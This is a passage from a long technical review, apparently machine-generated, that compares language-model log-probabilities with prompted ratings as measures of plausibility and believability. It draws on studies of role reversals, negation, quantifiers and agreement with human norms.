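A small test in Mandarin gave the opposite result. Given two sentences, GPT-3.5 assigned the right one a higher probability 60% of the time, but chose it about 80% of the time when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in a prompt.

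Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Similarly, a model that gives two conclusions the same believability rating may still assign them different probabilities. Researchers can check this only if they can see the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

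### Nannies, laptops and awards

Hu and Levy's prompts asked which word was likely to come next, and never asked whether an event was plausible. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, did ask. They used about 2,000 sentences in three sets of pairs:

- In one set, a person and a thing change places, which makes the event impossible: "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
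- In another, two people change places, which makes the event less likely but still possible: "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".
- The last set replaces one word, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". These are the 395 pairs that Hu and Levy used.

The first two sets also included passive versions of their sentences. People had already rated the sentences from 1 to 7, so the researchers could check how often the average human rating was higher for the plausible sentence.

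The models tested were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all openly available with 7 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how often each model gave the plausible sentence a higher summed log-probability.

| Pairs | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and thing swapped | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
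| Two people swapped | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| One word replaced | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The three models gave similar results, and all of them did worst on sentence pairs in which two people swap roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Nannies and boys can both tutor, so choosing the more plausible sentence requires information about who usually tutors whom. "The laptop bought the teacher" can be rejected using only the kinds of noun that go with "bought", since laptops don't buy things.

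These pairs are also the closest to the cigarette arguments. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" swap two categories, much as the nanny sentences swap two people. The accuracy of 0.71 to 0.82 is therefore probably a better guide to such conclusions than the figures above 0.9, but it is still rough, because a boy tutoring a nanny is an unusual event rather than a false general claim.

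### The same pairs with prompts

Kauf and colleagues also tried four prompts. The results for Mistral on the pairs with two people swapped show how much depends on the wording:

| Method | Base | Tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Show both sentences, ask which is more plausible | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Define plausibility, then ask | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
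| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | about 0.43 |
| Ask whether one sentence is plausible, yes or no | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

With the best prompt, the tuned model scored 0.84, well above the score from its own log-probabilities and about level with the score from the base model's. But Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt. Replacing "is plausible" with "makes sense" or "is likely" didn't change the general pattern. A researcher with a new model would therefore have to find a prompt that works for it, whereas the log-probability method needed no adjustment.

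The comparison in the table is harder for ratings, because the prompt produces a whole number for each sentence and a tie doesn't count as a success. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 7 are equal one time in seven, so random ratings would put the plausible sentence strictly higher in only 43% of pairs. The base model's 0.46 is barely above that. A whole-number rating also hides any preference too small to change it. An expected rating would preserve such preferences, so this experiment tested one of the weaker forms of rating.

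The yes/no prompt was scored more strictly than log-probabilities. With the prompt, a pair counted as correct only if the model favoured "Yes" for the plausible sentence and "No" for the implausible one. A model that always favours "Yes" scores zero on this test, even if it favours "Yes" more strongly for every plausible sentence. With log-probabilities, the plausible sentence only had to score higher than the implausible one. Part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.46 for the tuned model therefore comes from the scoring.

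Instruction tuning generally didn't improve log-probabilities in these experiments, though one might expect it to help by making a model less dependent on what people happen to write about. Of the nine comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, only one showed a significant improvement, for Mistral on the pairs with one word replaced. Two showed a significant decline, the larger being Mistral's fall from 0.82 to 0.73. Much of the difference came from sentences in the active voice. A researcher who wants norms for a tuned model should therefore measure that model, even if the base version seems to give cleaner scores.

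### When the context makes an odd sentence sensible

In their second experiment, Kauf and colleagues tested whether the scores change appropriately with the preceding sentence. They used 100 items from a study of language and the brain. One contains the odd sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." It makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween", but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child." A matching control sentence describes a bird with a little beak.

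Without any context, all six models usually gave the sentence about the bird a higher probability than the one about the girl. Adding the Halloween sentence usually raised the probability of the girl's beak, as it should. In a harder test, the Halloween sentence had to raise it more than the sentence about Anna did. The models passed on 90% to 99% of items when the researchers scored only the word "beak" and its equivalents, but on only 76% to 84% when they scored the whole sentence.

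The difference comes from the words after "beak". Once the model has read "beak", it assigns a higher probability to "and a bright yellow tail". Sometimes this probability is higher after the irrelevant context than after the helpful one. If mentioning the costume raises the log-probability of "beak" by 3 but lowers the total for the remaining words by 4, the whole sentence scores lower in the helpful context.

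This suggests scoring the word that makes a statement odd, if there is one. In "Some cigarettes are not addictive", that word is "addictive", and it comes last, so no later words can dilute the effect. In a longer conclusion it may come earlier. But scoring one word makes it harder to compare different conclusions, because the scored words differ in how common they are.

The original study had also asked people whether each sentence made sense. For all six models, the log-probabilities of the critical word matched the human pattern more closely than the yes/no answers did. Most base models tended to favour one answer throughout. The tuned models roughly followed the human pattern, but they were too likely to reject the girl in the canary costume and to accept sentences that made no sense.

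### Log-probabilities, ratings and choices on the same items

Elements of World Knowledge, or EWoK, is a test of basic knowledge about people, objects and space. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. For example, the contexts might be that Aalok likes Ben and that Aalok hates Ben, and the targets that they are friends and that they are enemies. Under the log-probability method, a model passes the item if it assigns "Aalok and Ben are friends" a higher probability after the first context than after the second, and "Aalok and Ben are enemies" a higher probability after the second than after the first.

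Each comparison in this design scores the same target sentence twice, so the sentence's length and word frequency cannot determine the result, as they could with the pairs above. But the design measures how well a sentence fits a context, whereas a believability norm concerns a statement on its own.

*Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) includes a pilot with 175 items about social relations. It gave the same instructions to 30 people and five models (GPT-2 XL and four versions of MPT with 7 or 30 billion parameters). Some people chose the context that made more sense with a given target, and others rated each combination from 1 to 5. The models did both. The models' accuracy was 0.49 to 0.53 with choices, 0.50 to 0.64 with ratings and 0.72 to 0.83 with log-probabilities.

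The detailed answers help to explain the poor result for choices. The base version of MPT 7B chose the context numbered 1 in 346 of 350 questions, whatever the contexts were. Its choices also matched the preferences implied by its ratings 83% of the time, the highest rate of any model (people reached 96%). But this agreement came almost entirely from a shared bias, since both methods nearly always favoured the first context.

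*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on the full set of 4,374 items, which covers 11 areas of knowledge. The models had 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and only six had further training for chat or instructions. People were right on 95% of the items. The best model, a tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, reached 80% using log-probabilities. Log-probabilities were more accurate than both kinds of prompt in nearly all cases, even though the prompts included two worked examples. The advantage was larger for smaller models.

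The scoring gave half a point when a model rated both contexts equally. Without that half point, the accuracy of ratings fell to 59% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the best of the twelve models reported this way. It fell to 2% for the base version of MPT 7B, which gave nearly everything the same rating. MPT 7B's log-probabilities were much more informative, with an accuracy of 73%.

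Log-probabilities worked better for some subjects than others. Average accuracy across the models was 86% for social interactions but only 62% for spatial relations, where people scored 96%. The choice of names and objects also affected the results. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored from 70% to 77% on five versions of the test that differed only in such details.

The researchers scored the models against the intended answers, which people sometimes got wrong. In one item, a bakery is north of Chao, Chao turns around, and the bakery is then south of Chao. This makes no sense, because turning around doesn't move a bakery, but participants often accepted it. A model that rejects this item is therefore correct but predicts the human ratings for it poorly.

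### Larger models and forced choice

Prompts did better in later experiments. The strongest evidence comes from *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), which tests how emphasis affects meaning rather than how believable a statement is. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" sounds right, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. With words such as "only", moving the emphasis can change whether a sentence is true. Both sentences in a pair are acceptable on their own, and only the context makes one better.

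Pasternak wrote 282 sentence pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 instruction-tuned models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences in context, asked the models to choose between them, and asked a yes/no question about each sentence separately.

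Sentence probabilities beat chance for every model, and in small models they beat both kinds of prompt. In some larger models, forced choice did better than sentence probabilities. The margin was wide in the 12-, 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, though in the first two it was wide with only one of the two wordings Pasternak tried. The 31-billion-parameter version chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. These were the three highest scores of any model and method in the study. Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice, especially in the larger models.

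Some of the difference from earlier work may come from how Pasternak scored the choices. Pasternak asked each question twice, with the better sentence as A and then as B, and combined the log-probabilities from both runs. Suppose a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.90 when A is the better sentence and 0.80 when B is. It would answer "A" both times and get one right. But the two correct answers have a combined probability of 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the model counts as correct. This scoring removes the effect of a constant preference for one letter, which would have given MPT 7B a poor score in the EWoK pilot. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because small models still did poorly with forced choice under it.

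Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without being asked to. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable for a reason unrelated to their meaning, which makes comparing them noisier. When the sentences are part of the question, it doesn't matter how likely the model would be to write them.

To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random punctuation, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a $:#book#:$", which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less for forced choice. Forced choice significantly beat sentence probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with the usual emphasis.

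The explanation could matter for measuring believability. Pasternak lists plainly false statements among the things models may tend to avoid writing, and suggests testing them next. Many conclusions in tests of belief bias are plainly false. If a tuned model avoids falsehoods in general, the probabilities of two unbelievable conclusions may be weak evidence of which one it finds less believable. The experiments on emphasis didn't test this, so it is still a conjecture.

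### An exception among small models

Model size doesn't explain every result. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models with at most 7 billion parameters understand what a speaker implies, and found that prompts beat direct probabilities in nearly all conditions. Someone who calls a film good usually implies that it isn't excellent, so Cho counted a model as correct if it preferred "The movie is not excellent" to "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good".

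This advantage may be smaller than it looks. The implied sentence contains the extra word "not", which tends to lower its probability whatever the model has learned about conversation. In the version with two options, the implied sentence was option 1, so a model that favoured "1" would have scored well without understanding anything. Still, prompts usually did better even when they showed one sentence at a time. The two methods correlated only weakly, typically at 0.10 to 0.25, so they were probably measuring largely different things.

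Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, investigated this separation in 21 openly available models. They tested whether a model's answers about grammar and next words predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, as they should if the model used its own probabilities to answer. They found no convincing evidence of this, and warn against treating prompted answers as a report of what string probabilities measure. Yet Pasternak notes that in the study's larger models, prompted answers were slightly more accurate than the probabilities, so an answer can evidently be right without being a readout of the probabilities.

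Pasternak suggests that prompts measure how a model interprets text it reads, while string probabilities measure what it would write. In a test of belief bias, the model reads the conclusion and then writes a verdict on the argument. If Pasternak is right, a prompted judgment may be closer than a string probability to what affects that verdict. A direct test would measure the same conclusions both ways and see which score better predicts the model's logical errors.

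### From ordering pairs to labelling conclusions

A method can order every pair correctly and still be unsuitable for labelling conclusions "believable" or "unbelievable", because labelling requires scores that are comparable across unrelated sentences. Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −20 to a true statement about dogs and −25 to a false one, and −35 to a true statement about vitamins and −40 to a false one. Its accuracy on the pairs is 100%, but any cut-off low enough to accept the true statement about vitamins also accepts the false one about dogs.

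The same thing happens with real sentences. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people usually write about one moon, and this affects the probability more than grammaticality does. Other properties affect the order even within a pair. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models were worse at telling possible from impossible events when the impossible word was more closely related to the context.

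Hu and colleagues found that the gap in log-probability between the two sentences of a pair tended to be larger when people judged one much more acceptable than the other. This held in both English and Chinese, but the judgments were about grammar. If it also holds for belief, researchers could use log-probabilities to find pairs of conclusions that differ strongly in believability for a given model, without placing either conclusion on an absolute scale.

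The model might still accept both statements in such a pair, one more firmly than the other. Finding out whether it rejects a statement requires a score with a meaningful midpoint, such as a rating or a yes/no answer. In Kauf and colleagues' experiment, the tuned version of Mistral accepted the plausible sentence and rejected the implausible one in only 46% of the pairs made by swapping two people. That is better than guessing, but far too unreliable for labelling individual conclusions.

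## Where log-probabilities go wrong

"The actor won the award" describes a more likely event than "The actor won the battle", but "award" also appears near "actor" more often than "battle" does. A model could therefore rank this pair correctly from word association alone. Researchers have built sentences in which the associated word is the less plausible choice, to distinguish word association from knowledge of which events are likely.

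### Parking tickets from brakes

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* used sentences from studies of human reading, each with one beginning and several possible endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in five ways:

- "doctor" is typical and related to the topic.
- "patient" is unusual but possible, and related.
- "guest" is unusual but possible, and unrelated.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
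- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

In all the impossible English sentences, a lifeless thing did something only a living one can do. The Mandarin items changed the verb instead, so that a student solved, hung, baffled or restrained a maths problem. A model passed an item if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each English comparison had 154 pairs, and each Mandarin one had 57.

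All were base models with up to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen. The paper's text gives their number as 35, but its table of English scores lists 40. The ranges below run from the worst model's score to the best model's, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 0.96–1.00 | 0.78–0.98 |
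| doctor | medication | 0.86–0.98 | 0.66–0.90 |
| patient | stamp | 0.87–0.99 | not tested |
| patient | medication | 0.69–0.79 | not tested |
| guest | stamp | 0.68–0.85 | 0.47–0.69 |
| guest | medication | 0.17–0.43 | 0.22–0.50 |

In the last row, where the possible word is unrelated and the impossible one is related, no model did better than chance in either language. Models usually gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". People had rated the impossible English sentences as clearly less plausible than the possible ones. Relatedness and typicality each affected accuracy even after controlling for word frequency.

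Larger models were no better at the hardest comparison. The lowest English score, 0.17, came from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, while the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, scored 0.41. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of ten models whose developers published copies saved during training. On the other comparisons, Pythia models improved with training, and the larger ones generally finished ahead. On the hardest one, none of them rose above chance during training, and some got worse. The 1.4-billion-parameter version fell from 0.43 early in training to 0.25 at the end.

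These results cover only one kind of impossibility, and the models are small by current standards. But it is easy to create the same conflict by accident when writing syllogisms. Log-probabilities may well rank the false conclusion "Some cigarettes are cigars" above the true one "Some cigarettes are gifts", because cigarettes are more closely related to cigars than to gifts.

### Differences among things nobody believes

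When association and plausibility agree, log-probabilities follow human ratings fairly well, except at the bottom of the scale. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked 50 people how likely someone was to do various things, on a slider coded from 0 to 100. They classed the events as probable (baking a cake inside an oven), improbable (inside an airfryer), impossible (inside a freezer) or inconceivable (inside a sigh). The average ratings for the four kinds of event were 92, 46, 5 and 4, respectively.

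The researchers compared the ratings with surprisal (the log-probability with its sign reversed), averaged over the tokens of the ending. They used three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In all five models, the average surprisal rose from each kind of event to the next and strongly predicted the human ratings. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four kinds, so the models had learned more than which phrases are common.

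Among the impossible and inconceivable events, however, surprisal varied widely while nearly all the human ratings were close to zero. Some of that variation is meaningful. When 149 other people sorted the descriptions into categories, they mostly put the freezer under "impossible" and the sigh under "nonsense", and the models' probabilities separated these groups too. But people thought both kinds of event about equally unlikely, so a researcher who treated log-probability as a scale of belief would wrongly conclude that some were much more believable than others.

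### Who ran away from the reporters?

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 Turkish sentences in which plausibility had to settle the meaning. One such sentence is about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Turkish grammar allows either person to be the one who ran, but a fashion model has more reason than a bodyguard to flee reporters. World knowledge favoured the noun in the bodyguard's position in half of the sentences and the noun in the model's position in the other half.

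The 86 participants whose answers Karakaş analysed chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when plausibility favoured it and 26.3% when it didn't, a difference of 38.9 percentage points. For the language models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, one for each reading. A Turkish GPT-2 chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 30% of the time in both conditions. A Turkish version of a small DeepSeek model chose it 10 points more often when plausibility favoured it. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, chose it less often when plausibility favoured it (70%) than when plausibility was against it (90%).

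With only 20 to 40 sentences per model, none of these shifts in choices was statistically reliable. The size of Qwen3's preference did differ reliably between the conditions, again in the wrong direction, but Qwen3 was tested on only 20 sentences. Karakaş also left out the strongest Turkish-capable models. Unlike the models, the participants also answered a direct question about who did what. The experiment is weak evidence about these models' knowledge, but it shows that comparing continuations can miss an effect of plausibility that is large in people.

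### Three statements about dogs and cats

The conclusions of syllogisms pose another difficulty, because a single word such as "all", "no", "some" or "not" can reverse their truth. For example, "No dogs are cats" is true, but changing "No" to "All" or "Some" makes it false. The table splits the log-probability of each of these three statements into two parts. The numbers are invented, and those for "Some dogs are cats" match the earlier example.

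| Statement | Truth | First three words | "cats" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs are cats | false | −11.90 | −6.70 | −18.60 |
| Some dogs are cats | false | −12.43 | −6.91 | −19.34 |
| No dogs are cats | true | −16.10 | −6.20 | −22.30 |

The true statement, "No dogs are cats", has the lowest summed log-probability because writers seldom begin a sentence with "No dogs are". The sums also make "All dogs are cats" about twice as probable as "Some dogs are cats". That ordering is incoherent as a set of beliefs, because if all dogs were cats, then some dogs would be cats.

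Scoring only the word "cats" removes the penalty for the unusual opening, and the true statement now ranks first. But suppose "mammals" has a log-probability of −3.0 after "All dogs are" and −5.0 after "No dogs are". Changing "All" to "No" then correctly makes "mammals" less probable and "cats" more probable. Yet "mammals" is still more probable than "cats" after "No dogs are" (−5.0 against −6.2), so the false statement "No dogs are mammals" scores higher than the true statement "No dogs are cats". Whether this happens in a real model depends on how much the first word shifts the probabilities compared with the association between "dogs" and the last word.

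### "Few" and "most"

*How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) tested two early language models, both recurrent networks, on sentences about typical events, such as prosecutors accusing defendants. The surprisal of the typical word differed little, and not reliably, between sentences with "few" and sentences with "most".

Two years later, Michaelov and Bergen reported in *"Rarely" a Problem?* that larger models were less accurate on sentences with "few". Their materials combined 120 phrases such as "postmen carry" with different quantifiers and endings. They counted a model as correct if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil" after "Most postmen carry", and the reverse after "Few postmen carry".

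In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) reanalysed the same probabilities and rejected this conclusion. The accuracy curves looked almost identical without the quantifiers, so the test was measuring how much probability a model assigns to postmen carrying mail, which is higher in larger models. It was also a questionable test of meaning, since "oil" is only one of many things that few postmen carry.

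Gupta instead held the last word fixed and changed the quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" should be more probable. Larger models did better on this test, but even the best, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gupta adds that people also tend to expect the typical word whatever the quantifier.

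These models are several generations old. In newer ones the quantifier has a more sensible effect, according to *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A generic is a statement about a kind, such as "Ducks lay eggs". The researchers put "All", "Most" or "Some" in front of generics and recorded which version made the rest of the sentence most probable in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, "All" fitted best for the properties that are most common within a kind, and "Some" for the least common. But "All" also fitted best most often in every model, for 37% to 71% of the statements in the smaller dataset, although many of those statements have obvious exceptions.

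### Birds cannot fly

Early results for "not" were worse. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested models such as Google's BERT, which fills in a missing word. The larger BERT gave "fly" a higher log-probability after "Birds cannot" (−0.3) than after "Birds can" (−0.5). It also ranked "dog" first both for what a beagle is a type of and for what a beagle is not a type of.

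The probability of the top answer was usually somewhat lower in the negated sentence. But Kassner and Schütze found no threshold that separated true affirmative statements from false negated ones across different facts. They suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text.

They also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial set of facts, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorized the sentences it had seen but predicted new ones poorly. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. The model therefore needed training in judging truth, which predicting text had not provided.

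*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt describes an animal that is an amphibian and the other describes an animal that is not. The researchers compared the scores of two answers, such as "frog" and "mammal". The right answer scored higher on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts, but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to guessing.

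Yet adding the negation shifted the odds toward the correct answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs. Suppose a model favours "frog" by 50 to 1 in the positive prompt and by 2 to 1 in the negated one. The word "not" has greatly reduced its preference for "frog", but the model would still call a frog an animal that isn't an amphibian.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. In the later layers, attention promoted words associated with the topic. Blocking most of this activity raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The models therefore processed the negation to some extent, but word associations then partly overrode the result.

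### What matched wording recovers

One defense of log-probabilities is that most of these failures come from comparing the wrong things. Gupta's reanalysis and the shift that Zhou and colleagues measured both support this. If the scored word stays the same and only the quantifier or negation changes, word frequency cancels out, and so does much of the association with the topic. In such comparisons, recent models usually change their probabilities in the right direction.

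As with any matched pair, though, these comparisons don't show whether a model accepts either statement. After "No dogs are", the model may still give "mammals" a higher probability than any true ending.

### Asking about the statement instead

Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" after a question keeps an unlikely opening such as "No dogs are" from lowering a statement's score. Abassy and colleagues compared log-probabilities with ratings that models gave when asked, using 84 statements that people had rated for acceptability. These included true category statements such as "Dogs are mammals" and reversed ones such as "Mammals are dogs". The average log-probability of the words after the subject correlated with the human ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, depending on the model. A score that corrects for sentence length and word frequency did no better, at 0.29 to 0.43. The same models'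 ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 to 0.84.

Asking a question doesn't remove the difficulty with negation, however. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked negated versions. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

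The six open models in the study repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. If the same holds for true-or-false questions, negated conclusions about the best-known facts will be the hardest to score, and researchers like to use those facts for clearly unbelievable conclusions. But "What isn't the capital of Spain?" is an unusual question, and finding an alternative answer is a different task from judging a negative statement, so the error rates for "No dogs are cats. True or false?" could be much lower.

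Negation in the question itself also causes errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on what follows from statements containing words such as "probable". Accuracy fell to near chance for questions that began "Does it not follow that", which can sound like a request for agreement. It didn't fall this way for "Is it not probable that", so the word "not" alone doesn't explain the drop. 25 of the models did better when the negation was a prefix, as in "improbable", than when it was the word "not". For Claude Sonnet the gap was 61 percentage points. A question about a negative conclusion should therefore be a plain "True or false?", with the negation only in the statement.

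Researchers can also check how a model handles negation on their own materials. Exactly one of the statements "Some dogs are cats" and "No dogs are cats" is true, so a model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to 1. If the model gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.40 instead of 0.75, at least one score is wrong, and neither is safe to use as a norm until the researcher knows which.

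## How closely model ratings match human norms

A model's ratings can match human norms in rank order, in level or in spread. Suppose people give four statements average ratings of 6.5, 5.0, 3.0 and 1.5 on a 7-point scale, and a model gives them 5.5, 4.6, 3.4 and 2.5. The order is the same and the correlation is 1, but the model's levels are closer to the middle of the scale. A researcher who keeps only statements rated 5 or higher would therefore keep two using the human ratings and one using the model's. The averages don't show spread, which is how much raters disagree about each statement.

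Most studies report correlations, which don't measure whether model and human ratings have the same average or spread. The studies mostly cover events, single words or metaphors. Only a few include category statements such as "Dogs are mammals" or disputed factual claims, which are closer to the conclusions of arguments.

### GPT-4 and four sets of sentences

Amouyal and colleagues made an early comparison, using three sets of sentences that psycholinguists had normed and one new set. They asked each model to rate every sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7, collected 20 ratings per sentence, and correlated the averages with the human ones. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and open models such as LLaMA and Falcon.

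| Example from the set | Sentences | Human ratings per sentence | Best model correlation | Split-half correlation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The park ranger documented which eagle the hunter had shot. | 120 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| The suspect changed the file. | 491 | about 20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| The knife had been recently sharpened. | 192 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| The nurse fetched the patient. | 50 | 40 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

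The split-half correlation is only a rough ceiling. The last column gives a more exact one. According to Conde and colleagues, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is the square root of the human averages' reliability. For the first set, the Spearman–Brown formula turns the split-half correlation of 0.94 into a reliability of 0.97, whose square root is 0.99. By this standard, the models had more room for improvement than they did by the split-half correlations, especially on the sentences about nurses.

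GPT-4 had the highest correlation on the first three sets and GPT-3.5 on the fourth. On the sentences about hunters and eagles, GPT-3.5 reached only 0.52 and the best open model, Falcon with 40 billion parameters, 0.38. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the unusual sentence structure lowered the correlations. Another possible reason is that the pairs in this set differ only in who did what to whom, a difference that smaller models also handled poorly in the sentences about nannies and boys.

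Examples in the prompt usually helped. One version of the prompt had 28 general examples, four for each point on the scale, and another had 21 that resembled the sentences in the set. Switching GPT-4 from general to similar examples raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.85 to 0.92 on the hunters and eagles set, but by less than 0.02 on each of the other sets.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, mostly made GPT-4's ratings match human ratings less closely. For each of the four sets, the researchers fine-tuned the model on human ratings from the other three and tested it on that set. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.62 on the hunters and eagles, from 0.81 to 0.72 on the knives and from 0.78 to 0.53 on the nurses. It rose only on the largest and most varied set, from 0.85 to 0.88.

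Conde and colleagues, whose guide covers norms for single words, got better results from fine-tuning, which raised the correlation between model and human familiarity ratings for English words from 0.8 to 0.9. Their test words came from the same collection as the training words, whereas GPT-4 had to apply what it had learned to new kinds of sentence. This probably explains much of the difference. But fine-tuning on human ratings makes no sense for a researcher who wants to know what the model itself finds believable, because it trains the model to answer as people do.

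### Why ratings can sort sentences but not match them

Amouyal and colleagues then tested whether experimenters could use the ratings in place of human norms to filter sentences. On the hunter and eagle sentences and on the largest set, GPT-4's ratings discarded implausible sentences very accurately while keeping most of the plausible ones. On the knife sentences, the researchers could keep about half of the plausible ones if they accepted that 10% to 20% of the sentences they kept would be implausible. The ratings also worked well for discarding plausible sentences, for experiments that need implausible ones.

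Experimenters also use plausibility ratings to find pairs of equally plausible sentences, such as "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern". They usually accept a pair if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its human ratings. Repeated ratings from a model vary too little for that test, so the researchers looked for a cut-off on the difference between GPT-3.5's two average ratings that would accept the same pairs, but found no useful one. As they accepted more pairs, the share of correct ones quickly fell to between 0.40 and 0.45. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 across the whole set, but the differences within pairs correlated at only 0.31.

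A high correlation leaves larger errors than one might expect. If the human averages have a standard deviation of *s* and the model's ratings correlate with them at *r*, the typical error in predicting a human average is

*s* × √(1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.85 and *s* = 1.8 points, the typical prediction error is 1.8 × √(1 − 0.7225), or about 0.95 points. Predicting the overall average for every sentence would give a typical error of 1.8 points, so even a correlation of 0.85 removes less than half of the error.

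An error of 0.95 points matters little when the sentences are far from the cut-off. If errors follow a normal distribution, a sentence with a predicted rating of 2 has about a 0.1% chance of a human average above 5, but a sentence with a predicted rating of 4.5 has a 30% chance. Matching two sentences is harder still, because both predictions have errors. When two sentences have the same predicted rating, the typical difference between their human averages is 0.95 × √2, or 1.34 points, and the averages fall within half a point of each other only 29% of the time. This would rise to about 44% if the predictions came from a second group of people whose averages correlated with the first group's at 0.94.

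Someone writing syllogisms for human participants could therefore use a model to throw out conclusions that are clearly too believable or too unbelievable. They would still need human raters to show that two particular conclusions are equally believable.

### Replacing one of eight raters

A later experiment tested whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had language models write sets of four sentences in which only the person changes. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. Each set was meant to have one clearly plausible sentence, one somewhat plausible, one somewhat implausible and one clearly implausible. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics sorted all 120 sentences from 30 sets into these categories.

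The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two raters choose the same category 65% of the time and would do so 25% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.65 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.53. They averaged a model's kappa with each of the eight people, then compared the result to the average kappa across the 28 pairs of people. The model passed if they could be 95% confident that its average trailed the people's by less than 0.05.

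This test adapts one from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The original compares a model with each human annotator separately, with an allowance for the model's lower cost, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

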